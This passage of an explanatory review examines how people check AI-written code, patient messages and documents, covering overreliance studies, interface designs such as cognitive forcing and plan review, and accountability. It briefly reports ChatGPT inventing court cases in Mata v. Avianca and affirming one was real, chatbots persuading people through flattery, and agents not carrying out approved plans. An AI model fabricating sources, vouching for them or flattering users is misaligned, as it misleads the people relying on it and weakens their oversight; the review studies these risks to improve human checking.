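None of these studies separates fondness for an assistant from the other reasons for accepting its work. Experience is the easiest of these to confuse with fondness, because people who like a tool tend to use it more. Suppose that automatic approval depends only on experience, with new users choosing it in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If 75% of the people who are fond of the assistant are experienced, compared with 25% of everyone else, then

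Fond users: 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%

Other users: 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%

The share of sessions with automatic approval would be 10 percentage points higher among fond users, even though fondness had no effect. A company could correct for this by comparing users with the same amount of experience, but Anthropic's records do not include how users feel about Claude.

Wu and colleagues found that 72% of developers thought agents made coding more enjoyable, but they do not report whether these developers approved more actions without close review. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, compared with 2% for differences between kinds of task. Fondness for the agent could explain some of the differences between developers, but so could tolerance for risk, the quality of the agent, or an employer's rules.

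The evidence for workload is slightly better. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor an agent while doing other tasks were more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. The correlation was only 0.24, and both answers came from the same questionnaire. Still, the result fits the finding from aviation research that people monitor a machine less when other work competes for their attention.

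Vella and Blincoe came closer to measuring attachment. They surveyed 95 software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and in the second survey asked how disappointed they would be to lose their AI tools. Like irritability without AI, such disappointment could reflect attachment or just the loss of a useful tool. The engineers reported that over the six months their work had shifted from creating code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. The researchers did not count errors, so they could not test whether the engineers who would miss their tools most also overlooked more mistakes.

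Social ties matter when people review one another's code. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a 2014 analysis by Gousios and colleagues of 659,501 pull requests that predated coding agents. An author's earlier dealings with a project and social connection to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. This might be favoritism, but maintainers also learn from experience whose code they can rely on. If a team had used an AI assistant for a year, it would be just as unclear whether favoritism or experience led them to accept its code.

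Reviewers may even be kinder to agents than to people. Farrag reports that in one Python project, crewAI, agents often missed chances to reuse existing code, yet reviewers responded to their contributions with more neutral or positive emotion than to human ones. The reviewers might have liked the agents, expected less of them, or seen no point in getting annoyed with software. The finding concerns the tone of reviewers' comments, which doesn't show whether they caught mistakes.

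## How knowledge workers check AI-written text

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, though this won't expose every flaw. Reports, memos and legal briefs have no equivalent test, so a reader will notice a wrong date only if she knows the right one or looks it up.

Writers may therefore rarely learn how often their assistant is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the right answers changes how often a chatbot persuades people. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. The researchers controlled how often the chatbot gave good advice. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with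 a record of bad advice persuaded them 21% of the time. When they did not see the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they did not learn to discount a chatbot that was consistently wrong.

The questions were hard, though. In a preliminary test, people choosing between two options got only 47% right, so participants had little knowledge to check the chatbot's claims against. Professionals who review text in their own field should do better.

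### Errors planted in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area would notice errors in AI-written text. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors received 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

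Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. In one, the patient had signs of a possible blood clot. The other treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Four of the 18 drafts contained an error. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. As a result, about 15% of the replies the average doctor sent still contained an error (4 × 2/3 ÷ 18).

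Some doctors edited a draft but still missed its error. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to correct each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unchanged. So for each draft, between 20% and 40% of the doctors changed something else and left the error in. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI text survives editing, but that measure would overstate how carefully these doctors checked.

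*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot. Biro and colleagues' results offer little support for this. Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the child's emergency, and at least 13 missed each of the other errors, although a sample this small could easily hide a real difference.

The experiment also had no group of doctors who answered the patients without AI drafts, so some of the missed errors may have little to do with the AI. A doctor writing from scratch would not have copied the AI's misspelled drug name, but she might still have mistaken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug.

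People can review other kinds of text much more successfully. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has dictated a note knows what she meant to say, and a misheard word often looks out of place. To notice a mistake in a fluent AI-written message about a stomach bug, she has to check it against the child's symptoms.

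Doctors may also be choosier about AI drafts when the patients are their own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in trials in working clinics, clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and almost always had to edit those they did use. But these edits may not have removed many errors. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient conversations in which AI drafts were often too long. A doctor might shorten such a draft without checking its facts.

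### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors relaxed because most drafts were sound. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across many occupations in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each person for three real examples of this use and kept 936. For instance, a nurse had used ChatGPT to write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetes patients, and a lawyer had used it to find laws relevant to a case.

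Participants said whether they had thought critically during each task, and they reported doing so in 59% of the examples. They also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues' model estimates how the odds of reporting critical thinking change when each rating rises by one point:

| One point more confidence in | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 |
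| One's own ability to do it without AI | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| One's own ability to evaluate the AI's output | 0.31 | 1.36 |

If the technical writer would report thinking critically in 60% of tasks of a certain kind, becoming one point more confident in the AI would lower that figure to about 43%, with nothing else changed. But a year of practice might also make her more confident in her own work and in her ability to judge the AI's. If all three ratings rose by a point, the odds of her reporting critical thinking would fall by only about 12%, because 0.50 × 1.30 × 1.36 is about 0.88.

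How well people thought the AI could do the particular task predicted whether they reported critical thinking, but their general trust in generative AI did not. That judgment of ability seems more like cognitive trust than fondness, although fondness might also have raised their opinion of the AI.

These findings are all self-reported. The researchers counted a wide range of activities as critical thinking, including improving a prompt and adjusting the tone of a draft, so participants who answered "yes" did not necessarily look for errors. In their written answers, 114 participants described comparing the AI's output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the references it gave. Others may have done so without mentioning it.

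Participants also sometimes confused needing less effort to use AI with needing less effort to think critically, often when they were happy with the result. Lee and colleagues had no record of which outputs contained mistakes, so they could not test whether people who reported thinking critically caught more mistakes.

Causation could also run the other way, since people who check carefully find more mistakes and may lose confidence in the AI. Some participants also had good reasons not to think critically. Fifty-five said a task was too trivial to need it.

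### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

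Some participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

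Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The effect on accuracy appears robust, since they found it in three experiments with 1,372 people. But the 80% figure probably overstates how common surrender was, because people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people would have been tempted to give anyway.

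The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, although people consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If it had no effect when people didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did (14.3 / 0.528). So of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer, perhaps 27 would have been right without the chatbot, and the other 53 would have been wrong anyway. This rough estimate assumes that people who consulted the chatbot were as good at the puzzles as those who didn't, and it could be off if they were worse.

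Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were designed to be wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers. A writer who has used an assistant may therefore feel more confident in a memo without having more reason to.

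Puzzles are very different from memos, so these rates may not apply to professional writing. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, but they answered the trust questions only afterwards, as in the first Dutch experiment.

### Invented cases in a court filing

A mistaken belief about what AI can do contributed to a well-known professional failure in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury lawsuit against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting 2023 filing cited court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz told the federal court in New York that he had not realized ChatGPT could make cases up. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes.

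Another lawyer at the firm, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers then reported that they could not find the cases. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

Nothing in the court's account suggests that Schwartz was fond of ChatGPT. He seems to have placed too much cognitive trust in it because he mistook it for a kind of search engine. LoDuca, by contrast, failed by relying on a human colleague. A second reader protects against errors only if she checks the sources herself, and her signature does not show that she has.

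One case doesn't show how often lawyers make this mistake, but it illustrates the risk of asking a chatbot to confirm its own work. Lawyers can at least search a legal database to check that a decision exists. But if the AI had cited a real decision and misrepresented its reasoning, Schwartz would have needed to read the decision to notice.

### Documents that look finished

People may also check a document less when it looks finished. A typed memo with headings and a neat table can look as if someone has already reviewed it. For its *AI Fluency Index*, published in February 2026, Anthropic used Claude to look for 11 behaviors in 9,830 conversations from one week in January. In 1,209 of these conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

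| What users did in the conversation | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Asked for changes or built on earlier answers | 94.1% | 84.5% |

When Claude produced an artifact, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question its reasoning (3.1 points). The samples are large enough that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

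The last row makes the result more surprising. Across the sample, users who kept refining Claude's work were more likely to question its reasoning than those who didn't (17.9% compared with 3.2%). Refinement was more common with artifacts, so we would expect questioning to be about 1.4 points more common as well. Users seem to have requested many changes without questioning whether the content was right, much like the doctors who edited a faulty draft but left the error in.

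The 3.7-point gap in fact-checking has several possible explanations that don't imply carelessness. Users may have checked artifacts outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. If only about one user in 27 did this, it could account for the gap. Some artifacts also need less fact-checking. Designing an app's layout, for example, involves fewer facts to verify than asking Claude for a legal analysis.

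Users who wanted an artifact also gave fuller instructions at the start. They clarified their goal in 64% of conversations, versus 49% of other conversations, and more often gave examples or specified a format. These instructions may have given Claude more of the context it needed, leaving users with less to point out later.

Anthropic suggests that polish may discourage people from asking questions, but it did not measure polish. It also grouped documents with apps and code, so its figures may not apply to people who check prose. Researchers could isolate the effect of polish by planting the same errors in a rough draft and a neatly formatted one, then comparing how many errors reviewers catch in each. The assistant could be equally friendly in both cases or have no personality.

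### Too little time to check

Some people check less because they are busy, not because they are careless or overconfident. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 participants said they lacked time for critical thinking. One sales representative, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time, and checking everything would have used up the time saved.

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment by giving some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, people solved 32.6% of puzzles with the time limit and 46.9% without it. But time pressure did not make people noticeably more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. They did so 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

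People under time pressure were much worse at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. When Shaw and Nave combined their experiments, participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the puzzle themselves in only 6% of cases under time pressure, compared with about 18% without it. They rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong in 14% of cases under time pressure, compared with about 6% without it. Some of them may have run out of time, since the researchers counted unfinished answers as incorrect.

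A reviewer in a hurry might sense that a sentence is wrong but not have time to work out what it should say. If researchers count only corrected errors, they will record this as a failure to notice. Asking reviewers to flag doubtful passages as well as correct them would distinguish errors they missed from errors they noticed but didn't fix.

The doctors who reviewed patient messages may have missed errors because they were tired or overworked, as Biro and colleagues suggest. But the experiment did not vary the doctors' workload, so it cannot show how much workload mattered.

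### Flattery, tone and fondness

None of these studies measured whether people were fond of their assistant. When Lee and colleagues asked participants why they had not thought critically, they mentioned a lack of time, their trust in the AI and their own lack of knowledge. The researchers do not list fondness as a reason, but people might not recognize it as a motive or want to admit it.

Eleven participants said checking was not part of their job. One wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left colleagues to verify and rewrite it. Managers reviewing ALEX-3's documents may also have felt less responsible for mistakes, but the marketer did have colleagues to catch them.

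After the task, 90% of the doctors agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were empathetic. These ratings do not show that a caring tone made the doctors less careful. The drafts expressed sympathy for the patients, not the doctors, and a doctor can approve of a kind reply without feeling any bond with the software that wrote it. Too few doctors were skeptical of the drafts to allow a useful comparison with those who trusted them.

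*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its discussion of cognitive surrender that Shaw and Nave's experiments do not show whether a more humanlike chatbot would have misled more people.

Jones and colleagues have the most suggestive evidence about social influence. In their conversations, flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with changing a participant's mind. However, they did not randomize which participants received flattery, so the adviser may have praised people who were already starting to agree with it. If so, the flattery was partly a result of successful persuasion.

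People can rely heavily on an AI without a long relationship. In the fourth experiment, participants followed the chatbot's advice 83% of the time, compared with 65% for advice from another person. They had at most five conversations with their adviser, each lasting no more than five minutes.

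## Interfaces that change how people check

People rely heavily even on chatbots they barely know, so making an assistant less likable would not be enough to make them check its work. Designers can instead change the checking step by asking users to think before they see an answer, marking the passages that most need a second look, making errors easier to find, or replacing many small approvals with a few large ones. None of the experiments on these designs measured whether users were fond of the AI.

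### Thinking before seeing the answer

Deciding that an answer looks plausible is easier than working one out. Cognitive forcing is meant to make people do some of their own thinking first. If they then disagree with the AI, they have a reason to look more closely.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, depending on the design, had to choose an ingredient first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

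| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people without AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than waiting for one.

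Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that people chose correctly on about 72% of those meals when they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. This is a rough estimate, and the difference could be due to chance. But if the same rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points. Forcing therefore makes most sense where the AI is often wrong or a missed error would have serious consequences.

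Users disliked the forcing designs less than the paper's abstract suggests. They rated them as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but their trust and their willingness to use the system often were not significantly lower. The evidence of dislike comes mainly from correlations, in which people who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. Users gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have liked a system less because they had caught its mistakes.

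Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people high in "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, more than others on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The gains in choosing the ingredient alone were similar, from 8% to 29% for people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% for others. Forcing seems to have helped both groups notice that the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, but people who enjoy thinking were more likely to go on and find the best solution.

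### Newer tests of forcing

More recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

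Forming a judgment first may not help people notice that a system is getting worse, either. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 24 physicians saw the AI's advice immediately and another 24 made their own assessment first. The AI became less reliable during the experiment, but only three physicians in each group mentioned this without prompting. When asked directly, 42% of those who saw the advice first said they had noticed a change, compared with 33% of those who judged first. The groups were too small for this difference to mean much. Trust fell slightly in both groups, so some physicians may have become warier without realizing why.

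The closest test for documents is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 214 people received five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, which the draft repeated. After a first look, one group answered questions about what a step in the plan assumed, a second about what would happen if a key step failed, and a third about both. A fourth group only clicked "Proceed".

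People who considered assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly less often than those who clicked "Proceed". The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than this comparison supports.

The paper's statistical model conflicts with its raw results. It estimates that the assumptions question more than halved the odds of accurate feedback, although the group asked that question had the highest raw accuracy. The model also reverses the order of the other groups and estimates higher accuracy on the faulty tasks, where raw accuracy was lower. Perhaps it treats inaccurate feedback as the outcome, in which case its estimates would favor the assumptions question. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

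Interviews with 12 other people show how such a question might help. One had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, they went back to the plan and realized the AI had assumed access to information it did not have.

Designers can also prompt users to think much earlier, while they are still writing. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, had 398 people write an essay about the four-day workweek. Some could ask a chatbot to write text from the start. Others had a chatbot that offered guidance but wrote no text until their own draft contained a position and a supporting argument. Afterwards, everyone checked eight AI-written passages without AI help. Four misreported evidence or drew conclusions that it did not support.

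| | Chatbot writes from the start | User must develop an argument first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 23.3 minutes | 28.0 minutes |
| Time spent checking | 22.2 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| Flawed passages caught | 49% | 49% |
| Effort reported while writing (1–7) | 4.47 | 5.15 |

The recall figures follow from the published rates for finding flaws and identifying their type. With the design, people caught the same share of flaws in almost five minutes less, which made up for the extra time they spent writing.

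Su and colleagues suggest that people who had developed an argument already understood the sources better. But a group that wrote the whole essay without AI took 21.0 minutes to check the passages, so thinking for oneself does not seem enough to speed up checking. Perhaps the chatbot's guiding questions helped.

Hiding the answer until someone asks for it may not make people much more willing to withhold judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated that willingness, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them seek advice less and answer more accurately. But they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without AI, whether the advice was optional or appeared automatically.

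Badly designed friction can also annoy users. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), one participant lost access to an answer before finishing it, had to reveal it again, and called this "a waste of time". Another said a design that required a lot of thought and writing could produce better answers, because most of the points would be their own. An office worker who finds a step pointless may learn to click through it.

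### Marking what might be wrong

An interface could help reviewers with limited time decide where to look. Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens and give each possible token a probability, so one option is to highlight the tokens that had a low probability.

But an unlikely token is not necessarily wrong. Suppose the technical writer's assistant names a folder "guide-files". That name might have a low probability because dozens of others were possible, even though it works. An outdated version number might have a high probability because it appears in thousands of old tutorials. Highlighting unlikely tokens would then draw the writer's attention to the folder name and away from the outdated version number.

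Another approach is to predict which tokens a programmer will edit and highlight those. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2024), Helena Vasconcelos and other researchers compared this with highlighting improbable tokens, in a study of thirty programmers working with code suggestions. Highlighting the likely edits helped them finish faster and make more targeted changes, while highlighting improbable tokens was no better than no highlights. However, programmers also edit code for style and may overlook some errors, and a system that learns from their edits could learn to overlook the same ones.

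Highlights can also draw attention away from unmarked text, much as the students in the flight simulator missed events that their aid did not flag. Suppose the writer normally catches 60% of errors. With highlights, she catches 90% of the errors in marked passages but only 20% of those elsewhere. If the highlights cover a share *h* of the errors, her recall is

0.9*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*)

Her recall exceeds 60% only if the highlights cover more than about 57% of the errors. If they cover 40%, her recall falls to 48%, even though the highlights help her find some errors.

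The assistant can also express doubt in words. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that signs of certainty or uncertainty affect overreliance. In one such experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

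Such a phrase is most useful if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If an assistant added "I'm not sure" to everything, users might become more cautious but would not get better at telling which answers to reject. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that current models cannot reliably express their uncertainty. A confidence percentage has the same weakness, and it may not help even when it is accurate. In the meal experiment, some people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately were also shown how confident the AI was when it was uncertain. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

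### Explanations and the cost of checking

Showing people a fluent explanation to help them find an AI's mistakes can make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely analyze each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online as they made decisions about teaching. Wrong AI suggestions led both groups to make more wrong decisions, whether the suggestions came as labels, with written reasoning or with highlighting. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the other participants did so 76% of the time. The tutors' experience seems to have helped, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasoning.

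Explanations helped in the maze studies when they made checking easy, since a person can follow a suggested route and see whether it crosses a wall. Explanations in office documents often don't make checking easier. If the assistant tells the writer to install version 4.2 of a program "because it is the most stable release", she has a reason to believe the claim but no easier way to check it. A link to the line in the release notes that lists the supported version would let her compare the version numbers in seconds.

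*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites research that fits this distinction. Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether or not the answers were correct, while sources could help people judge when to rely on the AI. *AI Watchdog* cites another study in which dividing a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions made the AI's work easier to check.

A link to a source does not help if nobody opens it or if the reader assumes the cited page must support the claim. Designers could reduce this risk by showing the relevant sentence from the source beside the draft. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on overreliance has used multiple-choice decisions. Those experiments do not test whether people can find the claims worth checking, which a writer must do before any evidence can help.

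### Why small differences in checking ability matter

Making checking easier can change how people work as well as how long checking takes. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that two workers with almost the same ability to spot errors may choose completely different ways of working.

In their model, a worker decides how likely she is to delegate a task to AI (*d*) and how much effort to spend checking the result (*s*). The chance that the finished task is right is

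(1 − *d*)*p*<sub>W</sub> + *dp*<sub>A</sub> + *d*(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)φ(*s*)*p*<sub>W</sub>

Here *p*<sub>W</sub> is the chance that the worker gets the task right herself, and *p*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that the AI does. The first term covers work she does by hand, and the second covers AI work that was right from the start. The third covers AI errors that she finds and then fixes by redoing the task. One version of the model gives her chance of finding an error as

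φ(*s*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−α*s*</sup>

With a higher α, the same effort reveals more errors. The worker chooses *d* and *s* to maximize her payoff after the costs of working and checking.

Suppose that writing a section of the guide by hand takes 30 minutes and produces a correct section 90% of the time. The assistant takes two minutes and is right 60% of the time. Each faulty section costs the writer 100 minutes, and she rewrites any section in which she finds an error. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each extra minute of checking costs the same. Three writers who differ only in checking ability would make these choices:

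| Errors found in ten minutes of checking | Best choice for the writer | Average time per section | Sections right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | Write by hand | 30 minutes | 90% |
| 49% | Delegate and check for 7 minutes | 14 minutes | 74% |
| 90% | Delegate and check for 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 89% |

A one-point difference in checking ability moves a writer from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it. The two choices are almost equally good for her, but delegating lowers the share of correct sections from 90% to 74%. Her employer may care much more about that drop than she does, because the employer also has to deal with unhappy customers.

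A better assistant can make some of these writers stop checking. If it gets 80% of sections right, the first two do best by delegating everything without checking it, which leaves one section in five wrong, twice as many as when they wrote by hand. The third writer still checks for about four minutes and gets 91% right. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that AI can widen the gap between strong and weak checkers.

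This is a theoretical result, and real workers may switch less abruptly because they don't know their own checking ability or the assistant's error rate exactly. The model also leaves out false alarms and considers one task at a time. Still, it shows why a small improvement to the review screen could backfire: a weak checker might start delegating work that she used to do well, even though she still can't catch most of the assistant's mistakes.

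### Reviewing a plan instead of every action

A coding assistant can present a plan for many actions and get approval once, instead of asking for permission before each one. Users can then correct a misunderstanding before the assistant builds on it.

But people can skim plans too. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another had skipped a section of a plan and later lost 30 minutes during deployment.

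The researchers built Waypoint to make plans easier to review. Each plan lists the assistant's assumptions and the evidence for them, the main decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and tests to show whether each stage worked. Details that only the assistant needs stay hidden until the developer opens them. The developer can reject an assumption, comment on a passage or add a test. The assistant starts coding only after the developer accepts the plan.

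Sixteen developers planned new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. Each reviewed one plan in Waypoint and another in the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| | Ordinary planning mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests and comments about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
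| Corrections or additions to the software's behavior | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

With Waypoint, developers made 2.7 times as many requests about tests and behavior but took 2.2 times as long. Much of the improvement might therefore come from the extra time spent on the plan. Waypoint may still be the reason they spent longer, since they chose how much time to take and did not rate the work as more demanding.

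The experiment did not show that developers caught more errors, since the researchers planted none and scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. Yet developers trusted Waypoint more and were more willing to let the agent proceed. This would be reasonable if their extra requests had improved the plan, but worrying if a clear layout had reassured them without helping them understand it.

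Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the assistant will follow it. After the experiment, agents carried out all 32 plans without human help. They followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests that developers had added in Waypoint, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. However, Waypoint also gave the agents different instructions for carrying out the plan, so the review screen may not have caused the difference.

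Every finished program passed the researchers' tests, including one from the ordinary mode that left out the planned web and mobile changes, so someone still has to compare the result with the plan. The coding itself took longer with Waypoint (21.7 minutes instead of 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 instead of $3.29), so it suits large changes better than small fixes. Fourteen of the 16 developers said it made them more confident about large or risky changes.

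### Redesigning a review screen

Suppose the technical writer's assistant currently shows her a finished installation guide, a cheerful message and an "Approve" button. The guide contains 40 commands. Her company could redesign the screen so that each change addresses a particular reason for missing errors:

| Change to the screen | Why she might otherwise miss errors |
|---|---|
| Before drafting, the assistant lists its assumptions, such as the reader's operating system | She relaxes and never questions the basis of the guide |
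| For commands that could delete data, she writes down what she expects before seeing the assistant's version | She reads risky commands with too little attention |
| Each command appears beside its output from a test computer, and each version number beside a line from the release notes | Checking takes too long |
| The screen shows how many of the assistant's recent commands turned out to be wrong | She overestimates its reliability |
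| "Wrong" and "Not sure" buttons sit beside each passage, outside the chat | She feels rude contradicting the assistant |
| The final page lists the passages she has checked and those that nobody has | She feels that the assistant shares responsibility |

The test computer would probably help most. In the earlier example, testing a command saved the writer an average of 1.8 minutes, too little to justify a five-minute test. If the software runs the commands and she needs only 15 seconds to read each result, checking all 40 takes ten minutes and saves an average of 72 minutes. This works even if she is very fond of the assistant. But she still has to read the results, because a command can do the wrong thing without producing an error message.

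The track record needs random checks. If the writer tests only commands that look suspicious, she will not learn how often the others are wrong. The software could choose five ordinary-looking commands at random from each guide for her to check more closely. If she found no errors in the 60 commands from 12 guides, the true error rate would probably be below 5%, assuming she recognizes errors when she tests for them. A software update could change that rate, so the count should restart after each one.

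The buttons would help with her reluctance to contradict the assistant only if she has noticed the error. The list of unchecked passages shows where the gaps are, but her employer still has to decide who is responsible for them.

Nobody has tested this combination, and making every change at once could make the screen so tedious that she clicks through it. In the experiment on writing plans, answering both kinds of question did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with answering neither. The company could start with the command outputs and release notes, which save her time, and ask her to write down her expectations only for commands that could do lasting damage.

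## Changing the assistant's tone and role, and the reviewer's responsibility

Without changing the review screen, a company can make a named person answer for the finished document, warn users that the assistant makes mistakes, or give the assistant a plainer manner and a different title. Accountability and warnings could work even on people who are very fond of the assistant, while a plainer manner is meant to make them less fond of it.

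### Making someone answer for the result

Being answerable for mistakes can make more checking worthwhile. In the earlier example, testing a command saved the technical writer an average of 1.8 minutes, so a five-minute test wasn't worth her time. But suppose that a missed error costs three customers an hour each, as well as the hour it costs her, and that her employer makes her answer for all four hours. Testing a command then saves four times as much:

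4 × 1.8 = 7.2 minutes

The test is now worth doing, however she feels about the assistant.

In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz tested whether accountability changes how people check AI output. They ran six experiments with 1,370 people, including 160 who worked in retail. Participants imagined doing a service job and reviewed work that an AI had supposedly produced. The researchers told some participants to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the work to a manager. They told others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the work.

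Three of the experiments report whether people accepted the AI's errors:

| What people reviewed | The AI's error | Felt accountability after strict / lax instructions (1–7) | Change in the odds of accepting the error per point of complacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts for a clothes shop (200 people) | The shop is always open | 6.07 / 5.63 | × 1.75 |
| The same posts | Every order ships free | 6.07 / 5.63 | × 1.60 |
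| A summary of customer feedback (160 retail employees) | Customers liked the color options | 6.03 / 4.87 | × 1.70 |
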